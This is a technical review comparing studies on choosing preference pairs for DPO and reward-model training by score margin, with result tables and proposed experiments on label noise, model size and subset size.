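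Length also explains some of the benefit. A reward model trained on the longest 10% of the Skywork pairs reached 73.0% accuracy, a little over a quarter of the way from the random subset's accuracy to the small-margin subset's.

The gradient argument supports these results only indirectly. It concerns the margins of the model being trained, which are all zero at the start of DPO, so every pair starts with the same weight. Qi and colleagues measured the margins of a different model that had finished training. Their ranking can match the weights only if the new model finds the same pairs hard as it learns. This is plausible, because subsets picked by three different models produced reward models within about one percentage point of each other.

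The weight is also only one factor in the gradient. The other is how much the margin changes when the model's parameters change. This is small when the two outputs are nearly identical, because most parameter changes then raise or lower both probabilities together. A pair of greetings that differ by one word can have a weight of 0.5 and still barely affect the model. The entropy argument has a similar weakness. A prediction of 50% may mean that the model hasn't learned which output is better, or that neither output is better, and training can help only in the first case.

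### The case for large margins

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, start from the fact that most datasets record only one label per pair. If 70% of people prefer an output, the ideal loss would give the two possible labels weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The actual loss gives the recorded label a weight of 1. For a single pair, the ideal loss differs from the actual one by

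$$(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where $p$ is the probability that people prefer the chosen output. Lin, Lu and colleagues square this error, average it over the dataset and split the result into two factors:

$$\text{MSE} = \big[\text{Var}(p) + (1 - E(p))^2\big] \times E(\Delta^2)$$

The factor in brackets is small when $p$ is high on average and similar across pairs. Since $p$ rises with the margin, the paper concludes that developers should keep pairs with large, similar margins.

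Splitting the formula this way requires $p$ and $\Delta$ to be independent, but under the Bradley-Terry model the margin determines $p$. Without the split, the error on a single pair is $\Delta(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which is zero at a margin of 0, peaks at 0.28 near a margin of 1.3, and falls to 0.03 at a margin of 5. The formula therefore doesn't justify discarding exact ties, where both labels produce the same loss. The argument works better with the slope of the loss, because training uses the slope to update the model. The slope from a single label differs from the ideal slope by $1-p$, which is 0.5 when both labels are equally likely and close to zero for a clear preference.

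The experiments are more convincing than the derivation. Lin, Lu and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic-HH, ranked the pairs by absolute margin and trained new reward models on subsets ranging from the top 40% to the top 90%. They then used each reward model to fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the language model's answers to the chosen outputs in the test set. The last row is for a model trained by DPO, with pairs ranked by implicit margin.

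| Model | Full dataset | Best random subset | Best large-margin subset | Share kept by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The comparison with the full dataset favours both the large-margin and random subsets, because each result is the best of several subset sizes. This doesn't give large margins an advantage over random selection, and they beat it by 6 to 11 points, which is more than sampling error on 512 test prompts would usually produce. Results generally got worse when the researchers kept less than half of the data, and they suggest that the remaining preferences were too simple. When they kept the pairs with the smallest margins instead, reward model accuracy fell below 50%.

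They also had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the labels in the fifth of pairs with the largest margins, but with fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest margins, where it also contradicted itself more often. Deng and colleagues also favour large margins, using the combined confidence of two scorers.

Gao, Li and colleagues use a different score but also keep the easy pairs. Selective DPO ranks UltraFeedback pairs by held-out loss and discards the half with the highest loss, which contains the pairs with small or negative margins. It raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from ordinary DPO's 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. The gains were even larger without length control, and Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers.

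In their view, hard pairs do damage mainly because they exceed the model's capacity, not because their labels are wrong. They tested this on Argilla-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset, by flipping the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still dropped when training reached these pairs. Changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs into every batch did not prevent the drop. The flipping test makes it unlikely that most of these labels were wrong, but a large minority could have been. If 40% of these labels were wrong, flipping them all would have raised the error rate to 60%.

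The published examples suggest a mixture of causes. In the easiest pairs, the rejected output giggles and bounces like a small child, while the chosen one just answers the question. About 60% of the way up the difficulty ranking, the labels are correct, but the tasks include adding very long numbers and translating Japanese into Filipino. The label looks wrong in one of the hardest pairs, where a user asks for punctuation and the rejected output provides it, while the chosen one adds a long description of the coast between Washington and Alaska.

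However, discarding hard pairs lowered Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The model scored 14.5% after Selective DPO and 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Part of the drop came from formatting, because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational form that the test didn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

In natural datasets, difficulty is hard to separate from label error because people make more mistakes on close comparisons. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues therefore assumed access to an *oracle*, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. They defined a pair's difficulty by the gap between the oracle's scores for the two outputs.

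Easier pairs consistently led to better results than harder ones for reward models, DPO and the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The advantage was greatest for small base models and persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute. These results are strong evidence that small-margin pairs don't give worse results only because scorers misjudge them. They don't show whether pairs the model has not yet learned are more useful for training than pairs it has.

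### When the margin is too large

The largest score gap isn't the best either. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied datasets built like Llama-UltraFeedback, in which developers pair the highest-scored of several generated answers with the lowest-scored one. The researchers instead chose seven points from the lowest score to the highest and tested all 21 ways of pairing them on four models.

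Pairs worked best when the rejected answer scored about two standard deviations below the mean. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss but a worse model, probably because of overfitting. Pairs with small gaps also did poorly. In one comparison, the model trained on them scored 34.63, while the model trained on better-constructed pairs scored 48.18.

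The gradient weights suggest a reason. If the rejected answer is repetitive or broken, the model quickly learns to separate it from the chosen one by some superficial feature. The margin then grows, and the model learns nothing more from the pair. This apparently happened with the highest-margin slice of Anthropic-HH. When there are many answers to choose from, the lowest score is also the most likely to be an error.

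How much this matters depends on the number of answers. If scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest-scoring of five answers is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so developers can safely use it. The lowest-scoring of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean.

### Combining the two margins

Huang and colleagues argue that keeping pairs with large margins and keeping pairs with small ones can both be right, because the margins come from different models. Their score, *alignment potential*, is the outside reward model's absolute margin minus the absolute margin of the model about to be trained.

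The same idea follows from the loss. Suppose people choose output A with probability $p$, and the model's margin in favour of A is $\Delta$. Labels for A push the model up with weight $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, and labels against A push it down with weight $\sigma(\Delta)$. The average push is

$$p\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) - (1-p)\,\sigma(\Delta) = p - \sigma(\Delta)$$

If an outside scorer's margin gives the right value of $p$, four simple cases show how the two margins interact:

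| | Model's own margin is 0 | Model's own margin is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside margin is 0 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Outside margin is 5 | **+0.49** | 0 |

The model learns the preference for A only when the outside reward model's margin is large and its own is small. If both margins are zero, half the labels favor each response and their effects cancel out. If both are 5, the model already has the right preference. A single label can still change the model under any of the four combinations of large and small margins, but when people are evenly split, the direction of that change is mostly chance.

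Huang and colleagues tested their measure by keeping the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, from datasets that ArmoRM had labelled. They trained most of their models with SimPO, a DPO variant that scores an output by its average log-probability per token. They also used SimPO's score to calculate the model's own margin, because DPO's implicit margin is always zero before training. Training on the selected pairs instead of a random 40% raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for another. The gains on Arena-Hard, which has more demanding prompts, were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting pairs only for a large outside margin, or only for a small own margin, also improved results, but by less.

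They also prove that always training on the pairs with the largest gap between current and target margins takes fewer than half as many steps as random selection. The proof assumes that the true preference probabilities are known and that every combination of prompt and output has its own parameter, so learning from one pair has no effect on other prompts.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, question whether developers have to discard pairs with small score gaps. They divided UltraFeedback into three tiers by the difference between GPT-4's ratings and trained a model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The results got worse as the gaps got smaller. They suspect the loss is the cause, because DPO can lower the probability of both outputs when they are similar.

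MixDPO trains on the easier pairs with DPO, starting with the largest margins. It then uses the remaining pairs for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen output and doesn't use the rejected one. By default, these are the 7,387 pairs with a rating difference below 0.5. The chosen output in a near-tie can still be a good example to imitate if both answers are good, but not if both are bad, and the rating difference doesn't show which is the case.

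For Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 14.4% with MixDPO and 9.4% with DPO. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored 16.6% and DPO scored 20.4%. Raising MixDPO's threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered its AlpacaEval win rate to 6.5%, and at 1.5 it was 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training. Hard pairs can therefore be useful, but the evidence covers only a small number of them.

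Pang and colleagues also retested Selective DPO, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. On Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO had a win rate of 30.4%, compared with 16.8% for DPO. After controlling for answer length, its win rate was 8.9%, slightly below DPO's 9.4%. In this test, longer answers seem to account for the whole advantage of keeping only easy pairs.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies use the words "easy" and "hard" for different measurements, as the table shows.

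| Study | Whose margin | Pairs used for preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | a model trained on the same data | largest 40% to 60% |
| Gao and colleagues | copies of the trained model, each trained on half the data | lowest 50% by loss |
| Qi and colleagues | another model, after DPO | smallest 10% |
| Huang and colleagues | outside reward model minus the trained model before training | largest 40% by difference |
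| Pang and colleagues | GPT-4's ratings | all but the smallest 12% |
| Wibisono and colleagues | oracle reward model | largest 20% |

Studies disagree partly because they take the margin from different scorers. Gao, Li and colleagues found that margins from ArmoRM and from GPT-4's ratings barely varied with their validation loss, so a pair that is easy for an outside scorer can be hard for the model being trained.

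The meaning of the model's own margin also depends on when researchers measure it. Huang and colleagues measure it before preference training, so a small margin means the model hasn't yet learned the preference. Gao, Li and colleagues measure it after training on other pairs, so a large margin means the model can learn the preference from similar examples. A pair with a small margin before training and a large one after training on other pairs would rank well under both methods.

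That doesn't reconcile Gao, Li and colleagues with Qi and colleagues, who also measure margins after training but keep the smallest. Qi and colleagues tested Selective DPO, the method developed by Gao, Li and colleagues, keeping the easiest 10% of pairs. It beat random selection for all four reward models, but for DPO its length-controlled win rate was lower than random selection's on three datasets and equal on the fourth. The comparison may be unfair, because Gao, Li and colleagues recommend keeping half the data and found that very small shares of easy pairs worked worse. Qi and colleagues also describe the method differently than its developers do.

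A direct test would sort one dataset into four groups by whether the outside margin and the model's own margin before training are each large or small. Researchers would train the same model on equally large samples from each group and on a random sample. If the average push explains the results, the group with large outside margins and small own margins should clearly perform best. If only difficulty for the model matters, both groups with small own margins should beat the others.

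Qi and colleagues' rule selects pairs with negative margins, starting with the most negative, and one of their results suggests that these pairs do harm. On SHP, a reward model trained on the 5% of pairs with the smallest margins was 62.8% accurate, while one trained on the smallest 10% reached 70.6%. Having fewer pairs is unlikely to be the only reason for the lower accuracy, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and about 6,000 pairs from UltraFeedback were enough to reach 73.3%.

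However, negative margins don't explain the conflicting results on Anthropic-HH. Lin, Lu and colleagues ranked pairs by absolute margin, so the pairs with the smallest margins were near-ties, and training on them pushed accuracy below 50%. Qi and colleagues ranked by signed margin, so their smallest-margin subset should have contained more wrong labels, yet it beat a random subset. The two studies used different scorers, and a reward model trained on the same labels may have partly memorised the wrong ones, which would move their margins from negative towards zero.

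To settle this, researchers could use a separate committee to remove every pair with a negative margin, then compare training on the smallest-margin and largest-margin pairs that remain. If the removal improves results much more for small-margin pairs than for large-margin ones, wrong labels were hurting the small-margin results. Running both scorers on Anthropic-HH with the same training setup would show whether the scorer caused the conflict.

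Wrong labels may be part of the reason hard pairs hurt training. In tests by Gao, Li and colleagues, hard pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback than on the cleaner Argilla-7k. But easy pairs also did better when an oracle supplied the labels, so label noise can't be the whole explanation. An experiment could settle the question by taking labels from a known reward model, flipping between 0% and 40% of them, and comparing subsets with small and large margins at each level. The flips should be more common among near-ties, as human errors are. If small margins do better at low noise and worse at high noise, developers could choose between them by checking a sample of labels for errors. If large margins do better even at 0%, cleaning the labels won't make hard pairs the better choice.

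**Larger models benefited from more of the hard pairs.** Gao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models on Argilla-7k, adding pairs from easy to hard. The best share of the data was 64% for the model with three billion parameters, 71% for seven billion and 81% for fourteen billion. The seven-billion-parameter model also did slightly better with its own ranking of the pairs than with the three-billion-parameter model's ranking. Wibisono and colleagues likewise found that easy pairs helped small models most.

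Model size can't explain the whole dispute, because choosing pairs with small margins beat random selection for Qi and colleagues' two-billion-parameter reward models. If the best share of pairs to keep continued to rise at the same rate, a model with around 70 billion parameters would benefit from every pair in Argilla-7k, but that is a long extrapolation from three data points. Researchers could check it by keeping the dataset, scorer and subset size the same, and training models from one billion to 70 billion parameters on the easiest pairs, the hardest pairs and a random subset. If the hardest pairs overtook the easiest as the models grew, the dispute would be mainly about capacity.

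## When does a small subset of text comparisons beat the full dataset?

After ranking the pairs, researchers still have to choose how many to keep. Most cleaning methods keep between 60% and 90% of a dataset, but Deng and colleagues trained on only 2,000 pairs, between 2% and 3% of each dataset. In one test, the resulting model won more than twice as often as a model trained on the full dataset.

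### Two thousand pairs against a whole dataset

Deng and colleagues first taught Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to follow instructions. They then trained copies of it with DPO on different selections of 2,000 pairs, going through each selection twice. For TL;DR and Anthropic-HH, GPT-4 judged the copies' answers to 400 test prompts, presumably against reference texts from the datasets, as in the original DPO experiments. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 compared their answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with those of Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

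The table gives the win rates. "Combined confidence" is the method that multiplies the odds from a public reward model and an implicit reward.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |
| Random 2,000 | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| Highest combined confidence | **83.25%** | 90.25% | **91.68%** |
| Reward model: most positive margins | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
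| Reward model: margins near zero | 42.00% | 76.50% | 73.29% |
| Reward model: most negative margins | 22.00% | 69.75% | 25.84% |
| Implicit reward: most positive margins | 30.75% | **92.25%** | 89.81% |
| Implicit reward: margins near zero | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
| Implicit reward: most negative margins | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |

On TL;DR, the smaller size alone explains little of the gap. Going from the full dataset to 2,000 random pairs gained about 10 points, and choosing the pairs by combined confidence gained another 37. Neither scorer achieved this by itself. The pairs that the implicit reward ranked highest even did worse than random ones, so each scorer must have ranked many pairs high that the other ranked low.

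The full-data result on TL;DR also looks unusually weak. Rafailov and colleagues reported a win rate of about 61% for DPO on the same task. They used a different model and a different judge prompt, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a poorly tuned full-data run would make any subset look better.

On Anthropic-HH, the full dataset of 86,372 pairs produced a win rate of 92.00%, compared with 90.25% for a subset of 2,000. With 400 prompts, that difference is within sampling error, so the subset did about as well. The public reward model did no better than random selection here and barely separated useful pairs from harmful ones. Its most negative pairs produced a win rate of 69.75%, only 12.5 points below its most positive ones. For the implicit reward, the difference was 60 points.

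Models trained on the most negative pairs did worse than models trained on random ones in all six cases. On UltraFeedback, training on 2,000 of the most negative pairs produced a model that lost about three quarters of its comparisons, when it would otherwise have won more than 80%. This is good evidence that these datasets contain harmful pairs, but it doesn't show how many, because only the worst 2% or 3% were selected.

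A badly chosen score can do even more damage. Deng and colleagues also ranked pairs by the difference in a difficulty score like the one in Yeh and Li's benchmark. The pairs with the most positive differences gave win rates of 1.75% on TL;DR and 11.25% on Anthropic-HH. The pairs with the most negative differences beat random selection on TL;DR but did much worse than random on Anthropic-HH, so a developer couldn't have known in advance which end of the ranking to keep.

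### Ten percent of UltraFeedback

The next experiments used larger models and a stronger opponent, a version of GPT-4. Deng and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data. The base version had only basic instruction training, and the instruct version was Meta's finished chat model. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback, base | Llama-UltraFeedback, instruct |
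|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 9.61% | 22.92% | 9.61% | 22.92% |
| Random 10% | 12.33% | 22.74% | 11.58% | 31.51% |
| Largest reward model margins | 16.61% | 26.28% | 21.11% | 35.10% |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.33% | 29.71% | 18.88% | 33.71% |
| Highest combined confidence | **19.53%** | **30.03%** | **21.67%** | **36.36%** |
| Full dataset | 17.32% | 28.64% | 19.92% | 32.31% |

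The combined method beat the full dataset in all four settings. Deng and colleagues report an advantage of around four points, which matches the raw win rates. With length control, the advantage ranges from 1.4 to 4.1 points and averages 2.4, so part of the raw gain came from longer answers.

The main benefit of using two scorers was avoiding the risk of choosing the worse one. On UltraFeedback, selecting data with the implicit reward alone came within 0.4 points of using both scorers, while selecting with the reward model alone did worse than training on the full dataset. On Llama-UltraFeedback, the reward model was the better scorer.

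Three further models got a 10% subset chosen in the same way:

| Model | Before DPO | Full dataset | Selected 10% | Gain over full, length-controlled | Gain over full, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.11% | 18.00% | 26.04% | 8.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.27% | 39.67% | 46.20% | 6.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.03% | 49.99% | 50.20% | 0.2 points | 2.9 points |

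For the largest model, the gain almost disappears under length control, though the subset still matches the full dataset with a tenth of the pairs. The smaller gain fits the finding that larger models can use more of the hard pairs, but two sizes of Qwen are not enough to establish a trend. For Mistral, training on the full dataset barely improved the model, so the eight-point gain may be due as much to that run as to the subset. The comparison doesn't include a random subset for any of the three models.

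Deng and colleagues also trained models with three methods related to DPO (IPO, KTO and SLiC). With each of them, the selected subset beat the full dataset on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The gain with IPO was over 12 points.

### Selecting from pairs the model has just written

In *iterative DPO*, the model being trained writes the answers itself. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. Each round, the current model wrote five answers per prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as a pair. The standard method trained on all 20,000 pairs, while the pruned version trained on 5,000 of them.

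After the third round, the base model had a length-controlled win rate of 32.31% when trained on a quarter of the pairs and 29.03% when trained on all of them. For the instruct model, the figures were 48.49% and 44.51%. In the first round, however, the base model trained on the quarter was 1.3 points behind.

The paper's introduction gives the instruct model's final scores as 48.49% raw and 54.99% length-controlled, but its results table reverses them. The table is probably right, because the raw score is higher in every other row for this model. If so, length control lowered the model's final score by 6.5 points.

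Pruning 75% of the pairs shortens a round by much less than 75%, because the answers must still be written and scored first. On four A100 GPUs, writing the answers for one round took about 1.5 hours and scoring them took about two. Training on all of UltraFeedback took nine hours, so we estimate that training would take about three hours on 20,000 pairs and 45 minutes on 5,000. Pruning would therefore shorten a round from roughly 6.5 hours to a little over four, not counting the time to compute implicit rewards.

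### How large margins could offset noise, and overshoot

Noise makes a model learn margins that are too small. Deng and colleagues call this *parameter shrinkage* and argue that selecting large margins pushes in the opposite direction, which they call *parameter inflation*. They assume that labellers respond to the true margin $\Delta^*$ plus an error $\zeta$, so that the chosen output wins with probability

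$$P = \sigma(\Delta^* + \zeta)$$

Suppose every pair has a true margin of 1, and the error is +2 for half the pairs and −2 for the other half. Labellers then respond to margins of 3 and −1, which correspond to probabilities of 95% and 27%. These average 61%, so a model that can't tell the two halves apart learns a margin shrunk from 1 to 0.45.

Now suppose a scorer uses the same distorted margins and keeps only the pairs with large ones. Selection keeps only the pairs whose errors raised the margin. Every remaining pair has a margin of 3, so the model learns 3, which is three times the true value, whereas the full dataset gave less than half the true value. To get exactly 1, the developer would have to keep about 48% of the pairs with a margin of −1, and the method has no way to find that percentage.

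The inflation depends on the scorer sharing the labellers' errors. If the scorer's errors were independent of theirs, it would tend to select pairs with large true margins, where a labelling error rarely changes the outcome. This would reduce the shrinkage without causing inflation. Real scorers probably fall between these two cases.

Inflation can continue indefinitely because, if one set of parameters ranks every selected pair correctly, doubling them all always lowers the loss further. The loss is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10, and it never reaches zero. Selecting only clear pairs makes it much more likely that a set of parameters will rank them all correctly, so Deng and colleagues consider early stopping or some other restraint essential.

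Training on a small subset can fail when DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model is too weak. With $\beta$ lowered from 0.1 to 0.01, models trained on 3,000 selected pairs from Llama-UltraFeedback still did about as well as those trained on the full dataset. But models trained on 6,000 large-margin pairs from UltraFeedback sometimes answered with repeated or garbled text, and their win rates dropped by more than ten points.

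In the Mistral run, the log-probability of the chosen outputs fell from −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected outputs fell from −600 to −4,600. This lowers the loss because the gap between them grew by 3,000, which is an implicit margin of about 30 even at a $\beta$ of 0.01. But the model also became far less likely to produce the chosen outputs. Reducing the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $3 \times 10^{-7}$ or stopping after one pass avoided the problem.

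Small subsets may also succeed by inflating margins. To fit a margin $m$, DPO needs a difference of $m/\beta$ between the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses. Doubling the margin therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If large-margin subsets work partly by inflating margins, a developer could get some of the same benefit from the full dataset by lowering $\beta$.

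### Removing errors and removing redundancy

Reports that "less is more" often merge two claims. One is that some labels are wrong and training works better without them. The other is that many pairs are redundant, so a few of them are enough.

These claims justify cuts of very different sizes. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect filter removes a quarter of the data, and any further cut discards correct labels. Removing errors therefore supports cuts of tens of percent, like the 10% to 40% that Yeh and Li tested. Cuts that remove redundant pairs aren't limited by the error rate and can reach 90% or more. But redundant pairs do no harm by themselves, so removing them saves computing time but shouldn't produce a better model if training is well tuned.

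Removing errors usually can't explain why a very small subset beats the full dataset. When 25% of the labels are flipped by accident, about four pairs provide as much information about close preferences as one correctly labelled pair. The table applies this to 100,000 pairs.

| Training data | Pairs | Equivalent number of correctly labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 100,000 | 25,000 |
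| Full dataset after a perfect filter | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Random 10% | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Perfectly clean 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Even a perfectly clean 10% of the data contains less information than the noisy full dataset unless more than 34% of the labels are wrong. A subset this small can still work better if 10,000 correct pairs already teach the model everything it can learn from the data. The extra information in the full dataset is then worthless, but random noise shrinks the estimated margins no matter how much data there is, so the full dataset would give a very precise estimate of margins that are too small. Systematic errors would have a similar effect.

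How redundant a dataset looks depends on the model and the test, partly because an easy opponent can hide the benefit of additional pairs. For Llama-3.2-3B, a random 3% of UltraFeedback did slightly better than the full dataset against Text-Davinci-003. For Llama-3-8B against GPT-4, a random 10% was clearly worse than the full dataset in three of the four settings. In the fourth, the instruct model on Llama-UltraFeedback, it achieved about 90% of the full dataset's improvement.

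Researchers could separate the two claims by comparing the best 10% with the full dataset minus its suspect pairs. Deng and colleagues' main comparisons don't include this cleaned dataset. If it did better, error removal would explain the gain, and the deeper cut would only save time. If the best 10% did better, large margins would have some further benefit, such as inflation. Wibisono and colleagues' oracle results already suggest that label errors don't fully explain the gain.

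### Removing tens of percent from open datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (*When Data Is the Algorithm*, 2025) tested the more moderate kind of cut on five public DPO datasets. They scored both outputs in every pair with FsfairX, a public reward model. In four of the datasets, its preference matched only 70% to 80% of the labels. They then trained two models on each dataset, once with all the pairs and once without the pairs where its preference differed from the label. The table shows the average score over 14 benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following.

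| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B: all pairs | Llama-3.1-8B: agreeing pairs | Qwen-2.5-7B: all pairs | Qwen-2.5-7B: agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

Filtering helped in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. These gains are small, but DPO itself adds little on these benchmarks. The Llama model scored 50.09 before DPO, and filtering UltraFeedback more than doubled the gain from training on it. The benchmarks use fixed answers or automatic checks, so the scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. FsfairX is less independent of UltraFeedback, because it was partly trained on that dataset.

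Djuhera and colleagues also combined the five datasets into a new mixture, UltraMix. Their first version kept only pairs with a good prompt, a difficulty above "very easy" and a label that agreed with the reward model. They also dropped pairs whose chosen output had a low reward and removed duplicate prompts. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the five. The two models trained on the mixture scored slightly higher on average than when trained on TuluDPO, but both got worse at code and at following precise instructions.

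The filters had made information-seeking questions and reasoning tasks rarer, so the researchers added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, and then 3,000 on information and reasoning with only average prompts. The final 190,000 pairs beat TuluDPO on all eight models tested, by 1.1 to 2.5 points, with 30% less data. Training the Llama model took eight hours instead of eleven, not counting the time to annotate the pairs.

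The paper attributes a gain on almost every benchmark to the last 3,000 pairs, but its own figures show that more than this must have changed. In the final step, the share of pairs from TuluDPO rose from 76% to 81%, or nearly 12,000 more pairs, while the number from UltraFeedback fell by about half. Either change could have caused the improvement.

The reward model's filter was not enough on its own. When Djuhera and colleagues built the mixture with only that filter, the Llama model scored 51.74, below TuluDPO's 53.96. Using every filter except that one gave 52.86, and using all of them gave 56.04. A mixture that takes every agreeing pair from five sources can easily contain too much of one kind of task, which may be why the filter helped within each dataset but not when the datasets were combined. The results don't include a random sample of 190,000 pairs from the same five sources, so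 we can't tell how much of the improvement came from combining the datasets and how much from choosing among the pairs.

### Choosing questions before the model answers them

In iterative DPO, if the model has to write and score every answer before selection starts, pruning shortens only the training. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the remaining work with DOTA, a method that selects 30% of the questions first and has the model answer only those.

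DOTA begins by answering a random 3% of the questions. It uses these to train an embedding model, which turns each question into a list of numbers so that questions with similar answer pairs are close together. It then groups all the questions into clusters, 125 of them for Anthropic-HH. Choosing which clusters to draw from is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. DOTA mostly draws questions from the clusters that have given good results so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

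The payoff is a score called *preference perplexity*:

$$\text{PFP} = \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

DOTA favors pairs where the current model is more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one. It therefore selects preferences that the model has not yet learned, while Deng and colleagues select clear ones.

The table compares the methods on questions from Anthropic-HH. A reward model labelled the answers, so no human preferences were involved. Each cell gives the average score on tests with objective answers, then the average on open-ended tests scored by an AI judge, except in the last column, which gives the computation for Llama-3-8B in exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations).

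| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-1.7B | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 39.3 / 57.2 | 49.4 / 69.2 | 42.9 / 69.2 | 5.8 |
| Deng and colleagues' method, 30% | 41.6 / 60.0 | 51.5 / 71.7 | 44.8 / 71.0 | 11.3 |
| DOTA, 30% | 42.8 / 61.9 | 52.6 / 73.0 | 45.6 / 72.9 | 6.0 |
| All questions | 42.4 / 62.0 | 52.9 / 72.7 | 45.8 / 73.7 | 19.8 |

DOTA roughly matched the full dataset using less than a third of the computation, and it scored higher in two of the six comparisons. We would expect this result from removing redundant data.

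Deng and colleagues' method beat random selection in all six comparisons but never matched training on the full dataset. In their own iterative experiments, it had beaten full-data training with a quarter of the pairs. The two tests differ in their questions, benchmarks and learning rates, among other things, and the learning rate was ten times as high in the six comparisons. Researchers may also put more effort into tuning their own method than a rival's. At the least, the method's advantage over full data doesn't automatically carry over to a new setup.

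The theory behind DOTA is weaker than its results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that a high preference perplexity means a large gradient. But in their derivation, the gradient depends on how quickly the log-ratio changes as the parameters change, and the log-ratio's current value doesn't determine that rate.

The score is also not adjusted for answer length. If a model gives every token a log-probability of −1, a pair with a 300-token chosen answer and a 100-token rejected answer scores 200, while a pair with answers of equal length scores zero. The method could therefore favour pairs that teach the model to write more. A judge's preference for long answers might explain some of the gain on open-ended tests, but it would hardly explain the gain on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

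### When filtering helps only some datasets

*Atla Selene Mini* ran a simpler test on the large datasets it filtered with ArmoRM. For individual datasets, it compared a subset chosen by the reward model with a random subset of the same size, such as 20,000 examples each. It measured the trained model's accuracy on pairwise comparisons and how well its grades correlated with reference grades.

Filtering clearly improved the results for some datasets and made less difference for others. The comparison isolates the effect of selection better than most, but it concerns a judge rather than a general chat model and doesn't show whether a subset would beat the full dataset.

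### What a fair comparison needs

A random subset of the same size is the most important control. Without it, a gain over the full dataset could just mean that the model needed less training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that an active selection method had little advantage over random selection in online DPO, where the model writes its own pairs during training. The study repeats its runs with several random seeds, which matters when the differences are this small.

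The compared models should also take equal numbers of training steps. Deng and colleagues went through every dataset twice, so the model trained on all of TL;DR took about 46 times as many steps as the one trained on 2,000 pairs. Selected and random subsets of equal size don't have this problem. There is no perfect correction for the full dataset. Stopping its run early amounts to training on a random subset, while repeating the small subset many times makes the model more likely to memorise it. Reporting results with each correction would show whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

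Finally, researchers should *tune $\beta$ and the learning rate for each data size*. The best settings for 60,000 pairs may change the model too little when there are only 6,000, and the best settings for 6,000 clear pairs may change it too much when there are 60,000 mixed ones. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) tested the same nine combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate on two preference datasets, with Qwen3 models of five sizes, and found that the best combination depended on the data. The datasets differ in content as well as size, so this doesn't show how the settings should change when a developer prunes one of them, but it does show that a setting copied from another dataset can put one side of a comparison at a disadvantage.

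| Study | Random subset of equal size | Equal steps | Settings tuned for each size | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
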